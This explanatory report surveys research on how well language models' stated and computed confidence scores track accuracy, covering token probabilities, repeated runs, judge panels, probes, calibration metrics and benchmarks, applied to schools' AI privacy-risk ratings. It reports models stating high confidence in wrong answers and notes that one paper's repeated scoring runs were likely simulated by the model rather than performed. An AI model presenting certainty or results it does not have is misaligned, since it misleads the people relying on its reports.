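*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with stated confidence on questions from the US medical licensing examination (the paper gives their number as both 2,522 and 2,487). Nine models, all from 2024 or earlier, gave an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100 in a fixed sentence, without explanation. For every model, the letter's token probability separated right from wrong answers better than the stated confidence did. Discrimination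 was 0.70 with stated confidence and 0.87 with token probability for GPT-4o, 0.58 and 0.84 for Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.51 and 0.71 for the small model Phi-3-Mini.

The token probabilities still overstated how often the answers were right. For Llama 3.1 70B, the cut-off that best separated right from wrong answers was 99%. Above it, 96% of the answers were right, and below it 59%. Brier scores average the squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. With token probabilities, they ranged from 0.09 for GPT-4o to 0.35 for Gemma 2 9B, and with stated confidence, from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.42 for Phi-3-Mini. A confidence of 50% for every answer would score 0.25, so Gemma's token probabilities were worse than that as percentages, although they still ranked its answers fairly well (0.74). GPT-4o, the most accurate of the nine models, scored almost the same with both methods.

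When the researchers combined the probabilities of every token in the answer sentence, discrimination for Llama 3.1 70B fell to 0.77, probably because most of those tokens belong to the fixed wording. The software should therefore count only the tokens that express the rating. On questions from the mainland Chinese medical examination, discrimination for Phi-3-Mini was only 0.56, close to guessing. A token probability can be high because the model has learned something false, and a small model's probabilities may do little to reveal such errors outside its strongest language or field.

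The experiment also avoided a difficulty that arises when a model reasons before it answers, as many current models do. Once the reasoning has concluded that the missing deletion date makes the risk high, any rating other than "high" would contradict the text, and the token's probability may be 99%. The probability the school wants is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

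P(high | documents) = Σ P(reasoning | documents) × P(high | documents, reasoning)

A single run shows only the probability of the rating given the reasoning in that run. If 70% of the possible chains of reasoning lead to "high" and 30% to "medium", each run will show close to 99% for whichever rating it reached, and none will show the 70%. Placing the rating before the reason in the record does not help if the model has reasoned before starting the record. Switching the reasoning off would remove the effect, but Althoubi's experiments suggest that the ratings might then be wrong more often.

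Token probabilities are also not always available. Anyone who runs an open model can read them, but users of a commercial model depend on what the provider's interface returns. In May 2024, Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and Gemini models because their interfaces did not return these probabilities. Providers change their interfaces and can treat each model differently, so a school would have to check the documentation for the exact model it uses, including whether it still provides probabilities when the model reasons before answering.

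### Running the same case several times

Repeated runs avoid the difficulty with reasoning, because each run produces its own chain of reasoning and the share of runs that give a rating averages over these chains. To measure self-consistency, the software sends the same prompt n times as separate requests. If four of five runs rate the privacy risk "high" and one rates it "medium", the rating is "high" and its share is 80%. The method works with any commercial model because it needs only the ratings, but it multiplies the cost by n. The temperature must be above zero, since otherwise the runs will be nearly identical whatever case is being assessed.

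Five runs give only a rough estimate of the share. If a model answers "high" in 80% of all runs, about a third of five-run batches will contain only "high" answers (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the school would then record 100%. The standard error of the share is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the number of runs. For p = 0.8, it is 18 percentage points with five runs and 9 with twenty.

More runs do not help detect the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues counted. Suppose the contract has a clause on deleting pupils' accounts when they leave the school, with no mention of their chats, and the model takes the clause to cover both. All five runs rate the risk "low", so the self-consistency is 100%, but a panel of data protection officers would rate it "high".

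How much computed confidence improves on stated confidence varies a good deal in recent models. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave four models 94 cases from a Korean teaching website, each with medical images and five answer choices. They collected 20 separate outputs per case and calculated how well different confidence scores separated right from wrong diagnoses.

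| Model | Stated confidence, first run | Share of 20 runs | Share × average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

For Gemini, the share of runs was far more informative than the stated number. For the other three models, one stated confidence did about as well as 20 runs. The comparison is imprecise because, with 94 cases, most of these values could be off by about 0.1 in either direction. The two columns also refer to different answers, the first column to the first answer and the second to the majority answer.

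The last column combines the two kinds of confidence by multiplying the share of an answer by the average confidence that the model stated for it. If the four "high" runs in the school's example had an average stated confidence of 85%, the combined score would be 0.8 × 85, or 68. It came out highest for three of the four models, by small margins. Han and colleagues also tested whether it helps to consider how the minority runs divide. Three runs for "high" and two for "medium" give a share of 60%, and so do three for "high", one for "medium" and one for "low", although the second batch is more scattered. A score based on entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread, separates the two:

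score = 1 − H / log₂ k, where H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of each rating and k is the number of possible ratings. The first batch scores 0.39 and the second 0.14. In the experiment, this score performed about as well as the simple share, so a school gains little by calculating it instead of just counting ratings.

Taking the majority answer from repeated runs can also improve the rating itself. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the majority answer after ten runs was right in 55% of cases, compared with 49% for the first answer, and ten more runs did not improve accuracy further. The other three models did not change significantly.

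### Separate runs and simulated runs

When a rating is a number, the average and spread of repeated scores can replace a share of answers. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* reports both for each criterion. Five models explained what puts merchants at each of five risk levels, then scored their own and one another's explanations. For example, GPT-5.1 gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet's text 9.0 ± 0.26 for accuracy and 9.8 ± 0.07 for completeness. These scores grade the explanations, not any merchant's risk.

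The paper describes ten independent scoring runs at a temperature of 0.7 but does not make clear whether they were separate calls to the model. An algorithm in the appendix generates ten evaluations in a loop, which would require separate calls, and then computes the statistics. But the printed prompt tells the model to perform the ten runs itself, then calculate and report the mean and standard deviation. The paper includes no record of individual calls or scores. If the researchers sent the prompt as printed, the model either wrote out the ten runs as text within one conversation or gave the summary figures without doing any runs.

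The published tables contain some evidence that the runs were simulated. Under the paper's method, each final score should equal the average of the five criterion scores. In the tables for judges that could see which model had written each text, 3 of 25 rows don't meet this requirement. For example, GPT-5.1's five scores for Claude average 9.22, but the final score is 9.02. In the table for Claude as judge, a mean of 8.8 appears sometimes with a spread of 0.40 and sometimes with 0.42. If the ten scores were whole numbers, eight 9s and two 8s, the two spreads would come from different standard deviation formulas, one dividing by ten and the other by nine. A single program would not normally use both. The question remains open because copying errors could explain some of these discrepancies, but simulated runs seem more likely.

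The meaning of "± 0.26" depends on how the scores were produced. Separate calls all start from the same text, so their spread shows how much the model's scores vary. If the model writes all the scores in a single answer, the first score is already in the text and can pull later ones towards it. If the model writes only the summary, the spread is another stated confidence, and the model may imitate the sample value of 0.3 in the prompt. A school that wants to measure self-consistency should therefore have its software send separate requests and calculate the spread.

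A model's scores can be consistent and still be far from experts' scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own text 9.34 ± 0.15, while 26 payments industry experts gave it 8.20 on average. The difference is more than seven times the spread in the model's scores.

### Asking several models

A school could also send its plan to five different models and use the share that choose the same rating as its confidence score. This needs no special access, but the school has to pay for every model and share its documents with every provider. The advantage is that different models may make different mistakes. If five models were each wrong about 20% of plans, independently, all five would be wrong on only 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, of plans.

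Different models' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, point out that models may share training texts, preferences learned from human feedback and ideas about good style, so they can agree for the same wrong reason. Suppose that all five models treat the words "fully compliant" in a supplier's brochure as evidence of low risk, and that this is a mistake for one plan in ten. The five ratings will agree on those plans, so comparing them cannot reveal the mistake. The panel will be unanimous and wrong on at least 10% of plans, about 300 times as often as independent models would be.

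The model judges in the merchant-risk study mostly erred in the same direction. They scored the texts 0.46 points higher on average than the human experts did, and scores were above the experts' in 23 of the 25 combinations of judge and text. The study's main measure of bias could not detect this because it compares each judge with the average of the other four, so the five deviations for any text add up to zero however lenient the whole group is. By this measure, GPT-5.1 looked harsh towards its own text, which it scored 0.33 points below the other judges' average, but its score was within 0.01 points of the experts'.

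Ba and colleagues measured how often panels are wrong, using five benchmarks in which 5 to 17 models each choose between two options, such as the better of two answers. The majority's choice differed from the reference in 19 to 37% of cases. Some references were human preferences, so part of that figure may reflect questions on which people disagree. A score based only on the division of votes is the same for every unanimous panel, whether the panel is right or wrong.

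Their remedy looks for other signs of an unreliable verdict and needs no reference ratings. It starts from the token probability that each judge gives to option A. Where possible, the researchers collected this probability again with the options in reverse order, and for two benchmarks also with a stricter criterion or an instruction to check the evidence first. They then fitted this model to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), of each probability:

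log-odds = a·q + b + δ + κ + error

The term q is the preference that the panel shares on this case, a is how strongly the judge follows it, and b is the judge's general leaning towards A. The effect of a changed prompt has two parts, δ for all judges and κ for this judge in particular. From the fitted model, the software derives three warning signs:

- The panel's combined preference is close to even.
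- The judges' own probabilities are close to even or differ from what the other judges' answers predict.
- The probabilities move when the prompt changes.

Each sign becomes a percentile z, between 0 and 1, relative to a set of other cases, and the risk score combines them:

risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

A single extreme sign is enough to produce a high risk score. In one case where all the judges chose the same wrong answer, the first two signs were unremarkable, at 0.65 and 0.48, but the probabilities shifted so much with the prompt that the third sign was at the top of its scale. The risk score was 0.967, which is a position in a ranking and not a 96.7% chance of error.

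The gain was modest. Averaged over the five benchmarks, discrimination was 0.70, compared with 0.67 for the best simpler score, which uses the average token probability. Among the half of the cases with the lowest risk scores, the majority verdict was wrong in 14.7%, compared with 17.4% when the simpler score was used. In cases where every judge voted the same way, the method's discrimination was 0.69, while any score based on votes alone would be no better than chance, at 0.5. All three signs can still be low if the judges share a misreading that persists through every change of prompt, and the researchers warn that a low score does not guarantee a correct verdict.

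The full method needs token probabilities, but a school could use the changed prompts without them. It could list the levels from high to low instead of low to high, or ask for the evidence first, and check whether the privacy rating changes.

### Training a probe on internal states

Probes can in principle detect errors that repetition misses, because they learn from cases in which the right answer is known. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained them for models that compare two answers, reason in writing and then give a verdict. The researchers ran each judge on cases with a known right verdict and stored the activation at the last token. They marked each verdict as right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0) and fitted a linear formula to predict that mark from the activation. Its output ŷ minimises the Brier score over the N training cases:

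loss = (1/N) Σ (ŷ − y)²

For a new case, the software applies the formula to one activation, which adds very little computing to the run. The whole procedure takes about a tenth of the computing needed for ten repeated answers.

The researchers trained and first tested the probes on cases from a collection of about 23,000 pairs of answers. They then tested the probes on two collections not used in training. The table gives the calibration error for two of the eight judges.

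| Test | Judge | Stated confidence | Share of ten runs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong answers, as in training | Llama 70B | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| Right or wrong answers, as in training | Qwen 32B | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| JudgeBench (new and difficult) | Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench (new and difficult) | Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench (new and easier) | Llama 70B | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
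| RewardBench (new and easier) | Qwen 32B | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probes did best on familiar cases and kept much of their advantage on JudgeBench. On RewardBench, where the judges were usually right, the probes' estimates were too low, while the high confidence that models tend to state happened to match their accuracy. Radharapu and colleagues argue that low estimates are an advantage where false assurance would be harmful. But they also mean that a probe can carry over a level of uncertainty from its training cases that does not suit new ones. The probe's results were weaker for another judge, GPT-OSS 20B. In three of four tests, confidence based on the share of ten runs that agreed had a smaller calibration error than the probe.

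The prompts also asked the judges to express their uncertainty in words before the verdict. The activation at the end can reflect those words, so the probe may work partly by detecting hedges that a reader could see in the text.

A probe needs the model's activations, so only someone who runs an open model can build one. The school's supplier might do so, but it would need a large set of plans with reference ratings. It would also need a new probe whenever it changed the model, because another model's activations have a different structure. The published probes were trained on pairs of chatbot answers on subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Only tests on privacy ratings based on long contracts could show how well a probe would detect wrong ones.

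## What it means for confidence to track accuracy

Confidence scores can be tested against reference ratings in the same way whether the model states them or software computes them. Scores are calibrated if they match the share of ratings that are right, and they discriminate if they tend to be higher for right ratings than for wrong ones. Scores can have either property without the other.

Suppose a supplier uses an assessment tool to rate 40 schools' plans on five criteria each, and a panel of experts rates the same plans. The tool uses only two confidence scores.

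| Confidence score | Ratings | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 120 | 90 | 75% |
| 70% | 80 | 52 | 65% |
| Both together | 200 | 142 | 71% |

The tool is overconfident at both levels, by 15 and 5 percentage points. It discriminates a little, because ratings with the higher score are right somewhat more often. But a reader who checked only the 70% ratings would find just 28 of the 58 mistakes.

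### Expected calibration error

To calculate the average gap between confidence and accuracy, known in full as the expected calibration error (ECE), the tester sorts the ratings into groups with similar scores, called bins, and weights each bin's gap by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of ratings in bin b and N is the total number of ratings. In the example, ECE = 0.6 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.65 − 0.70| = 0.11.

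ECE does not measure discrimination. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a tool that always states its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero. On the supplier's 200 ratings, a tool that always gave 71% would be perfectly calibrated, but a head teacher who saw 71% on all five lines would not know which one to doubt.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out within a bin. Suppose a tool gives 80% confidence to 50 privacy ratings and 50 security ratings. If 90% of the privacy ratings and 70% of the security ratings are right, the ECE is zero, although the scores for both criteria are off by ten points. Chance, however, makes a well-calibrated tool look worse than it is. With 20 ratings in a bin, the observed share of correct ratings will differ from a perfectly calibrated score of 80% by about seven points on average.

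### Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. With p for the confidence score and y for the outcome (1 for a right rating, 0 for a wrong one), the formula is

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

A rating given with 90% confidence has a squared error of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. At 70% confidence, the squared errors are 0.09 and 0.49. The average across the example's 200 ratings is (90 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81 + 52 × 0.09 + 28 × 0.49) / 200 = 0.218.

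Like the training reward of Damani and colleagues, which contains the same squared penalty, the Brier score favours stating the true chance of being right. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. If a rating has a chance r of being right and the tool states p, the average penalty is

(p − r)² + r(1 − r)

The second term depends on how difficult the cases are. It is 0.25 for ratings that are right half the time and 0.0475 for ratings that are right 95% of the time, so a low Brier score can come from easy cases alone.

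The always-71% tool has a Brier score of 0.206, which is better than the discriminating tool's 0.218. The 0.218 has three parts: overall accuracy contributes 0.206 (0.71 × 0.29), miscalibration adds 0.0145, and the difference in accuracy between the two groups subtracts 0.0024. The always-71% tool scores better because it avoids the miscalibration penalty, which is larger than the reduction it misses.

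### Area under the ROC curve

The third measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. To draw the curve, the tester moves a cut-off through the confidence scores and plots the share of right ratings above it against the share of wrong ratings above it. The area underneath has a simple meaning, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counted as half:

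AUROC = Pr(p_right > p_wrong) + ½ Pr(p_right = p_wrong)

The example has 142 × 58 = 8,236 pairs of one right and one wrong rating. In 90 × 28 = 2,520 of them, the right rating has a score of 90% and the wrong one 70%. The scores are equal in another 4,156, each of which counts as half. AUROC is (2,520 + 2,078) / 8,236, or about 0.56, a little better than the 0.5 expected from chance.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model can inflate all its scores by the same amount without changing its AUROC. A tool that gave 99% to every right rating and 95% to every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC of 1, although a reader would take both numbers as near certainty.

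| Tool, on the same 200 ratings | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 70%, as in the example | 0.11 | 0.218 | 0.56 |
| Always 71% | 0 | 0.206 | 0.50 |
| 99% if right, 95% if wrong | 0.28 | 0.262 | 1.00 |

The 0.28 treats the two scores as separate bins. A single bin from 90 to 100% would give 0.27.

Pooling the criteria can also make AUROC misleading. Suppose a tool gives 90% confidence to all 100 of its privacy ratings, of which 90 are right, and 60% to all 100 of its security ratings, of which 60 are right. Across all 200 ratings, its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.70. Within each criterion, however, its AUROC is 0.5 because the scores are all the same, so they can't be used to tell which school's privacy rating is wrong. Tests of criterion-by-criterion assessments should therefore calculate these measures for each criterion as well as overall.

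*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends reporting a calibration gap together with a proper scoring rule and a ranking measure, and *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports ECE, the Brier score and AUROC for similar reasons. All of these measures still require enough cases. In the supplier's test, the 15-point overconfidence at the upper level is almost four times its standard error. The ten-point difference in accuracy between the two levels is only one and a half times its standard error, so it might be due to chance.

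### The two properties come apart in real models

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports a case similar to the always-71% tool. The stated confidence of Gemini 3.5 Flash had an ECE of 0.076 and an AUROC of 0.809. The researchers then applied histogram binning, a correction that replaces each score with the share of right answers among earlier cases with similar scores. ECE fell to 0.004, and AUROC fell to 0.575. Binning gives all answers in a bin the same score, which can erase differences between them. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same correction lowered AUROC only slightly, from 0.851 to 0.836.

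Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) give an example of the reverse case in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least an even chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then tried to prove or disprove it. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The average stated probability was 61.7%, but the model settled nine, or 10.3%. Its ECE was 0.513 and its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time.

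Even so, the model tended to give higher scores to the problems it went on to settle. AUROC was 0.714, and the model settled 4 of the 17 problems it had scored at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. Because there were only nine successes, the true AUROC could be almost 0.2 lower or higher. The set-up also favoured overconfidence, because a model that picks the problems it thinks it can solve will pick many whose difficulty it has underestimated. And the model was predicting whether it would succeed, whereas a confidence score on a risk rating is about an answer that already exists.

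### ConfidenceBench

To test stated confidence in commercial models, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, wrote 200 questions with four options each. They keep the questions private so that models cannot learn the answers in training. There are 50 in each of four categories:

- Spatial reasoning: where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down.
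- High-precision mathematics: calculations in which a single rounding error leads to one of the wrong options.
- Word lookup: for example, the fifth word of a certain chapter of a Harry Potter novel.
- Unknowable questions: for example, the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

Fifteen models, three of which are GPT-5 at different levels of reasoning effort, answered every question three times. The researchers prompted them for an answer and the probability that it is correct, from 0 to 100, and told them that 25 means random guessing. The baseline is a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875, which someone would get by guessing at random and always stating 25%.

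For a stricter comparison, the last column of the table gives the Brier score that a tool with the same accuracy would get if it always stated that accuracy as its confidence. For accuracy a, this score is a(1 − a).

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
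| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
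| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Five models had worse Brier scores than the guesser's 0.1875. Their confidence scores aren't necessarily worthless, because the guesser is right only a quarter of the time and would be useless as an assessor. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better than if they had given their own overall accuracy as their confidence on every answer. By the same comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about the same, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite far worse. Flash-Lite gave nearly all its answers a confidence of either about 25% or between 80 and 100%, and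 its confidence had little relation to whether it was right.

The two top models have the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered more questions correctly, while Claude Opus 4.6 gained more from varying its confidence. Opus's Brier score was 0.079 below the constant tool's, compared with 0.040 for Gemini. Opus was underconfident in all four categories.

The human baseline is one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer had a lower ECE than any model and gained more from varying confidence. However, one person cannot represent people in general, and the published figures are slightly inconsistent. The volunteer's accuracy in the four equal categories (88, 92, 56 and 28%) averages 66%, which is 4.5 points, or nine questions, below the reported 70.5%.

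On the unknowable questions, the better models tended to give a confidence of 25% even though they were right far more often than that. Presumably the options gave clues, since some colours are more common for kiosks than others. The prompt may also have encouraged low scores by naming 25 as the number for guessing. ffrench-Constant and colleagues consider underconfidence preferable to overconfidence in most uses, which is reasonable when a false assurance does more harm than an unnecessary check. But ECE and the Brier score treat a ten-point gap the same in either direction.

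Refusals also complicate the comparison, because the researchers scored each one as a random answer with 25% confidence. A refusal therefore receives an average penalty of 0.1875, while a wrong answer given with 90% confidence receives 0.81. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer to 18.7% of the questions. Across the models, most refusals concerned word lookups, often because of copyright.

Larger models had better Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation, and GPT-5 did worse at low reasoning effort than at standard effort. The gap between standard and high effort was within the variation between runs. Newer models were not always better, as Flash-Lite shows.

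The same two leaders had large calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder benchmark of 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge. Scale AI, which publishes a leaderboard for it, calculates calibration error from the models' stated confidence as the root of the mean squared gap, so large gaps count for more than in ECE. According to Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 45.9% of the questions correctly with a calibration error of 50%, and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 34.4% correctly with an error of 46%. Some of that error may come from mistakes in the answer key. An outside review suggested that around 30% of the answers to the benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and a model that is confident and right counts as overconfident if the key is wrong. Even so, the results differ too much from those on ConfidenceBench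 to treat calibration as a fixed property of a model.

### Medical questions by specialty

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), at the Charité hospital in Berlin, looked for the same kind of variation within one subject, medicine. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, they gave six models 100 multiple-choice questions from each of 20 medical specialties. In a second prompt, they sent the model's answer back and asked for a confidence score from 0 ("definitely uncertain") to 100 ("definitely certain").

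| Model | Accuracy | Average ECE over 20 specialties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was almost as accurate as GPT-5 but more overconfident. Differences between specialties were larger than those between models. Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. Boie and colleagues therefore recommend reporting calibration by specialty, since a dangerous area can go unnoticed in a pooled figure. The same reasoning supports reporting calibration separately for each of a school's five criteria.

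The ECE of 0.041 for skin may be mostly noise, because each model's ECE in a specialty is calculated from 100 answers. A perfectly calibrated model that was right 90% of the time and spread its answers evenly over four bins would have an ECE of about 0.05 by chance. Averaging over six models does not remove this error, because ECE can't be negative. The 0.141 probably reflects real miscalibration. The study reports only accuracy and ECE, not AUROC or the Brier score, so its results don't show whether a doctor could use the scores to pick out the wrong answers.

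### Models released since mid-2026

Evidence on newer models is more scattered, and most of it shows overconfidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models from six companies on questions they had to answer from evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence score of at least 90%. With clean evidence, those answers had an average confidence of 98.5% and were right 82.9% of the time. When the relevant evidence was buried, the figures were 98.4% and 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 spread its scores more widely, but with clean evidence, only 13 of the 20 answers it scored between 80 and 89% were right.

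Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, compared models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated on the text questions. On 1,000 questions that combine text and images, all eight models were overconfident, Sonnet 5 by 10.1 percentage points and the worst by 59.6.

*Blind Spots* (2026) had models predict whether they would complete command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, a large open model, overestimated its success by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success by 38 and 41 points. But larger models are not always better calibrated. In the agent tests of *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a frontier model was more accurate than a 32-billion-parameter model on the same questions, but its calibration error was about twice as large (0.248 versus 0.125).

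Discrimination was better than calibration in some of these tests. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the author of a text without a list of candidates. When Claude Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of 25% or more, it named the right person 87% of the time. A 25% cut-off was therefore useful for selecting answers that were likely to be right, although a score just above 25%, taken literally, would mean that the model was wrong about three times in four.

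Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes tests of the model, reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer about which it was unsure. On a test of factual knowledge, the model was right more often than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but also gave more false answers. The test adds a point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining to answer. Answering therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%, so the test measures whether the model can judge when its chance is above that threshold, but not whether it can tell a 70% chance from a 90% one.

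The card also has a test called "Overconfidence", on which Opus 5 scored close to the maximum. It checks whether the model reads the documentation for an unfamiliar command before running it, but it doesn't measure whether a stated percentage is accurate. The card's section on honesty and hallucinations contains no ECE, Brier score or AUROC, so a school using Opus 5 for its assessments could not learn from that section how often the model is right when it states 85% confidence.

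### From exam questions to risk ratings

Some of these results may carry over to risk assessments. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model evaluates its answer while producing it and draws on that evaluation when it writes a confidence score. This mechanism is not specific to trivia or medicine. If it also operates on risk ratings, the scores should tend to be higher for right ratings than for wrong ones, even if the percentages are too high.

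But a multiple-choice question has a correct answer fixed before the test, while the reference for a rating such as "Privacy: high risk" is a judgement, and another panel might choose "medium". A model could interpret the contract correctly and still have its rating marked wrong, so its confidence would have to account for the panel's rating habits as well as the model's own mistakes. In the Charité study, the models were most overconfident in social and preventive medicine. Boie and colleagues suggest that such fields may require more interpretation of context and have less clear-cut answers, but they did not test this explanation, and the questions may simply have been harder.

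Confidence can also fail to track accuracy on tasks that call for judgement but have a correct answer. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on inferring a writer's age from a text. For five of them, stated confidence had no relation to whether the answer was right, or was higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a high score was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right. Guessing an age from prose is very different from reading a contract, but in both tasks the model must weigh weak clues and can't check its answer by calculation.

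How much a low calibration error shows also depends on how the correct answers are distributed. Test designers can spread them evenly over the options, so that guessing earns 25% on a four-option question, but risk levels are not balanced in this way. If a panel rates 60% of all lines "medium", a model that writes "medium, confidence 60%" on every line will be perfectly calibrated even if it has read none of the plans. A supplier who advertises a low calibration error for risk ratings should therefore also report how often the most common rating would have been right, and the AUROC for each criterion. More direct evidence has to come from tests on risk estimates and criterion judgements themselves.

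## Evidence from risk estimates and criterion-by-criterion judgements

To produce the school's record, the model judges a document against one criterion at a time and estimates how much risk the plan carries. Researchers have tested confidence scores on each task, mostly in education and medicine.

### Grading answers one rubric item at a time

A model that grades with a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain, decides for each point whether a student's answer makes it. Apart from the subject, this is close to the school's assessment, in which the model also judges one criterion at a time. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, tested seven open models on this task with three datasets: long answers in chemistry (RiceChem, with 8,392 responses and 27 rubric items), short answers in science (SciEntsBank, 10,804 responses) and short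 answers about electronics (Beetle, 3,559 responses). Each verdict was "yes" or "no" and counted as right if it matched the label in the dataset.

The researchers calculated three confidence scores. For stated confidence, the model wrote a whole number c from 1 to 10, which they rescaled to 0–1 as (c − 1)/9, so a 9 became 0.89. Self-consistency was the share of five runs that gave the majority verdict. Token probability was the combined probability of all spellings of the verdict word.

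Averaged over the seven models and three datasets, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.166 for stated confidence, 0.229 for self-consistency and 0.235 for token probability. The table shows averages for the four larger models, which have 70 to 120 billion parameters. The last column gives the share of verdicts that a teacher could accept without checking while keeping the error rate among them to at most 10%.

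| Dataset | Confidence score | Right verdicts | ECE | AUROC | Accepted at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Stated | 74.2% | 0.150 | 0.612 | 3.8% |
| RiceChem | Self-consistency | 75.4% | 0.218 | 0.563 | 0.0% |
| RiceChem | Token probability | 74.4% | 0.250 | 0.644 | 0.0% |
| SciEntsBank | Stated | 78.3% | 0.121 | 0.639 | 31.0% |
| SciEntsBank | Self-consistency | 78.3% | 0.198 | 0.550 | 0.4% |
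| SciEntsBank | Token probability | 78.1% | 0.215 | 0.657 | 19.8% |
| Beetle | Stated | 73.5% | 0.156 | 0.635 | 16.6% |
| Beetle | Self-consistency | 72.7% | 0.249 | 0.539 | 0.1% |
| Beetle | Token probability | 73.2% | 0.262 | 0.618 | 1.2% |

All three scores were too high. Of the stated and token-probability scores combined, 86% were above 0.8. In the repeated runs, all five verdicts agreed in 89.5% of cases, which implies an average self-consistency of about 97%. Only about 74% of the verdicts were right, and this 23-point gap accounts for almost all of the ECE of 0.229. The models mostly repeated their mistakes, as Tan and colleagues found on other tasks, so running each case five times added very little information.

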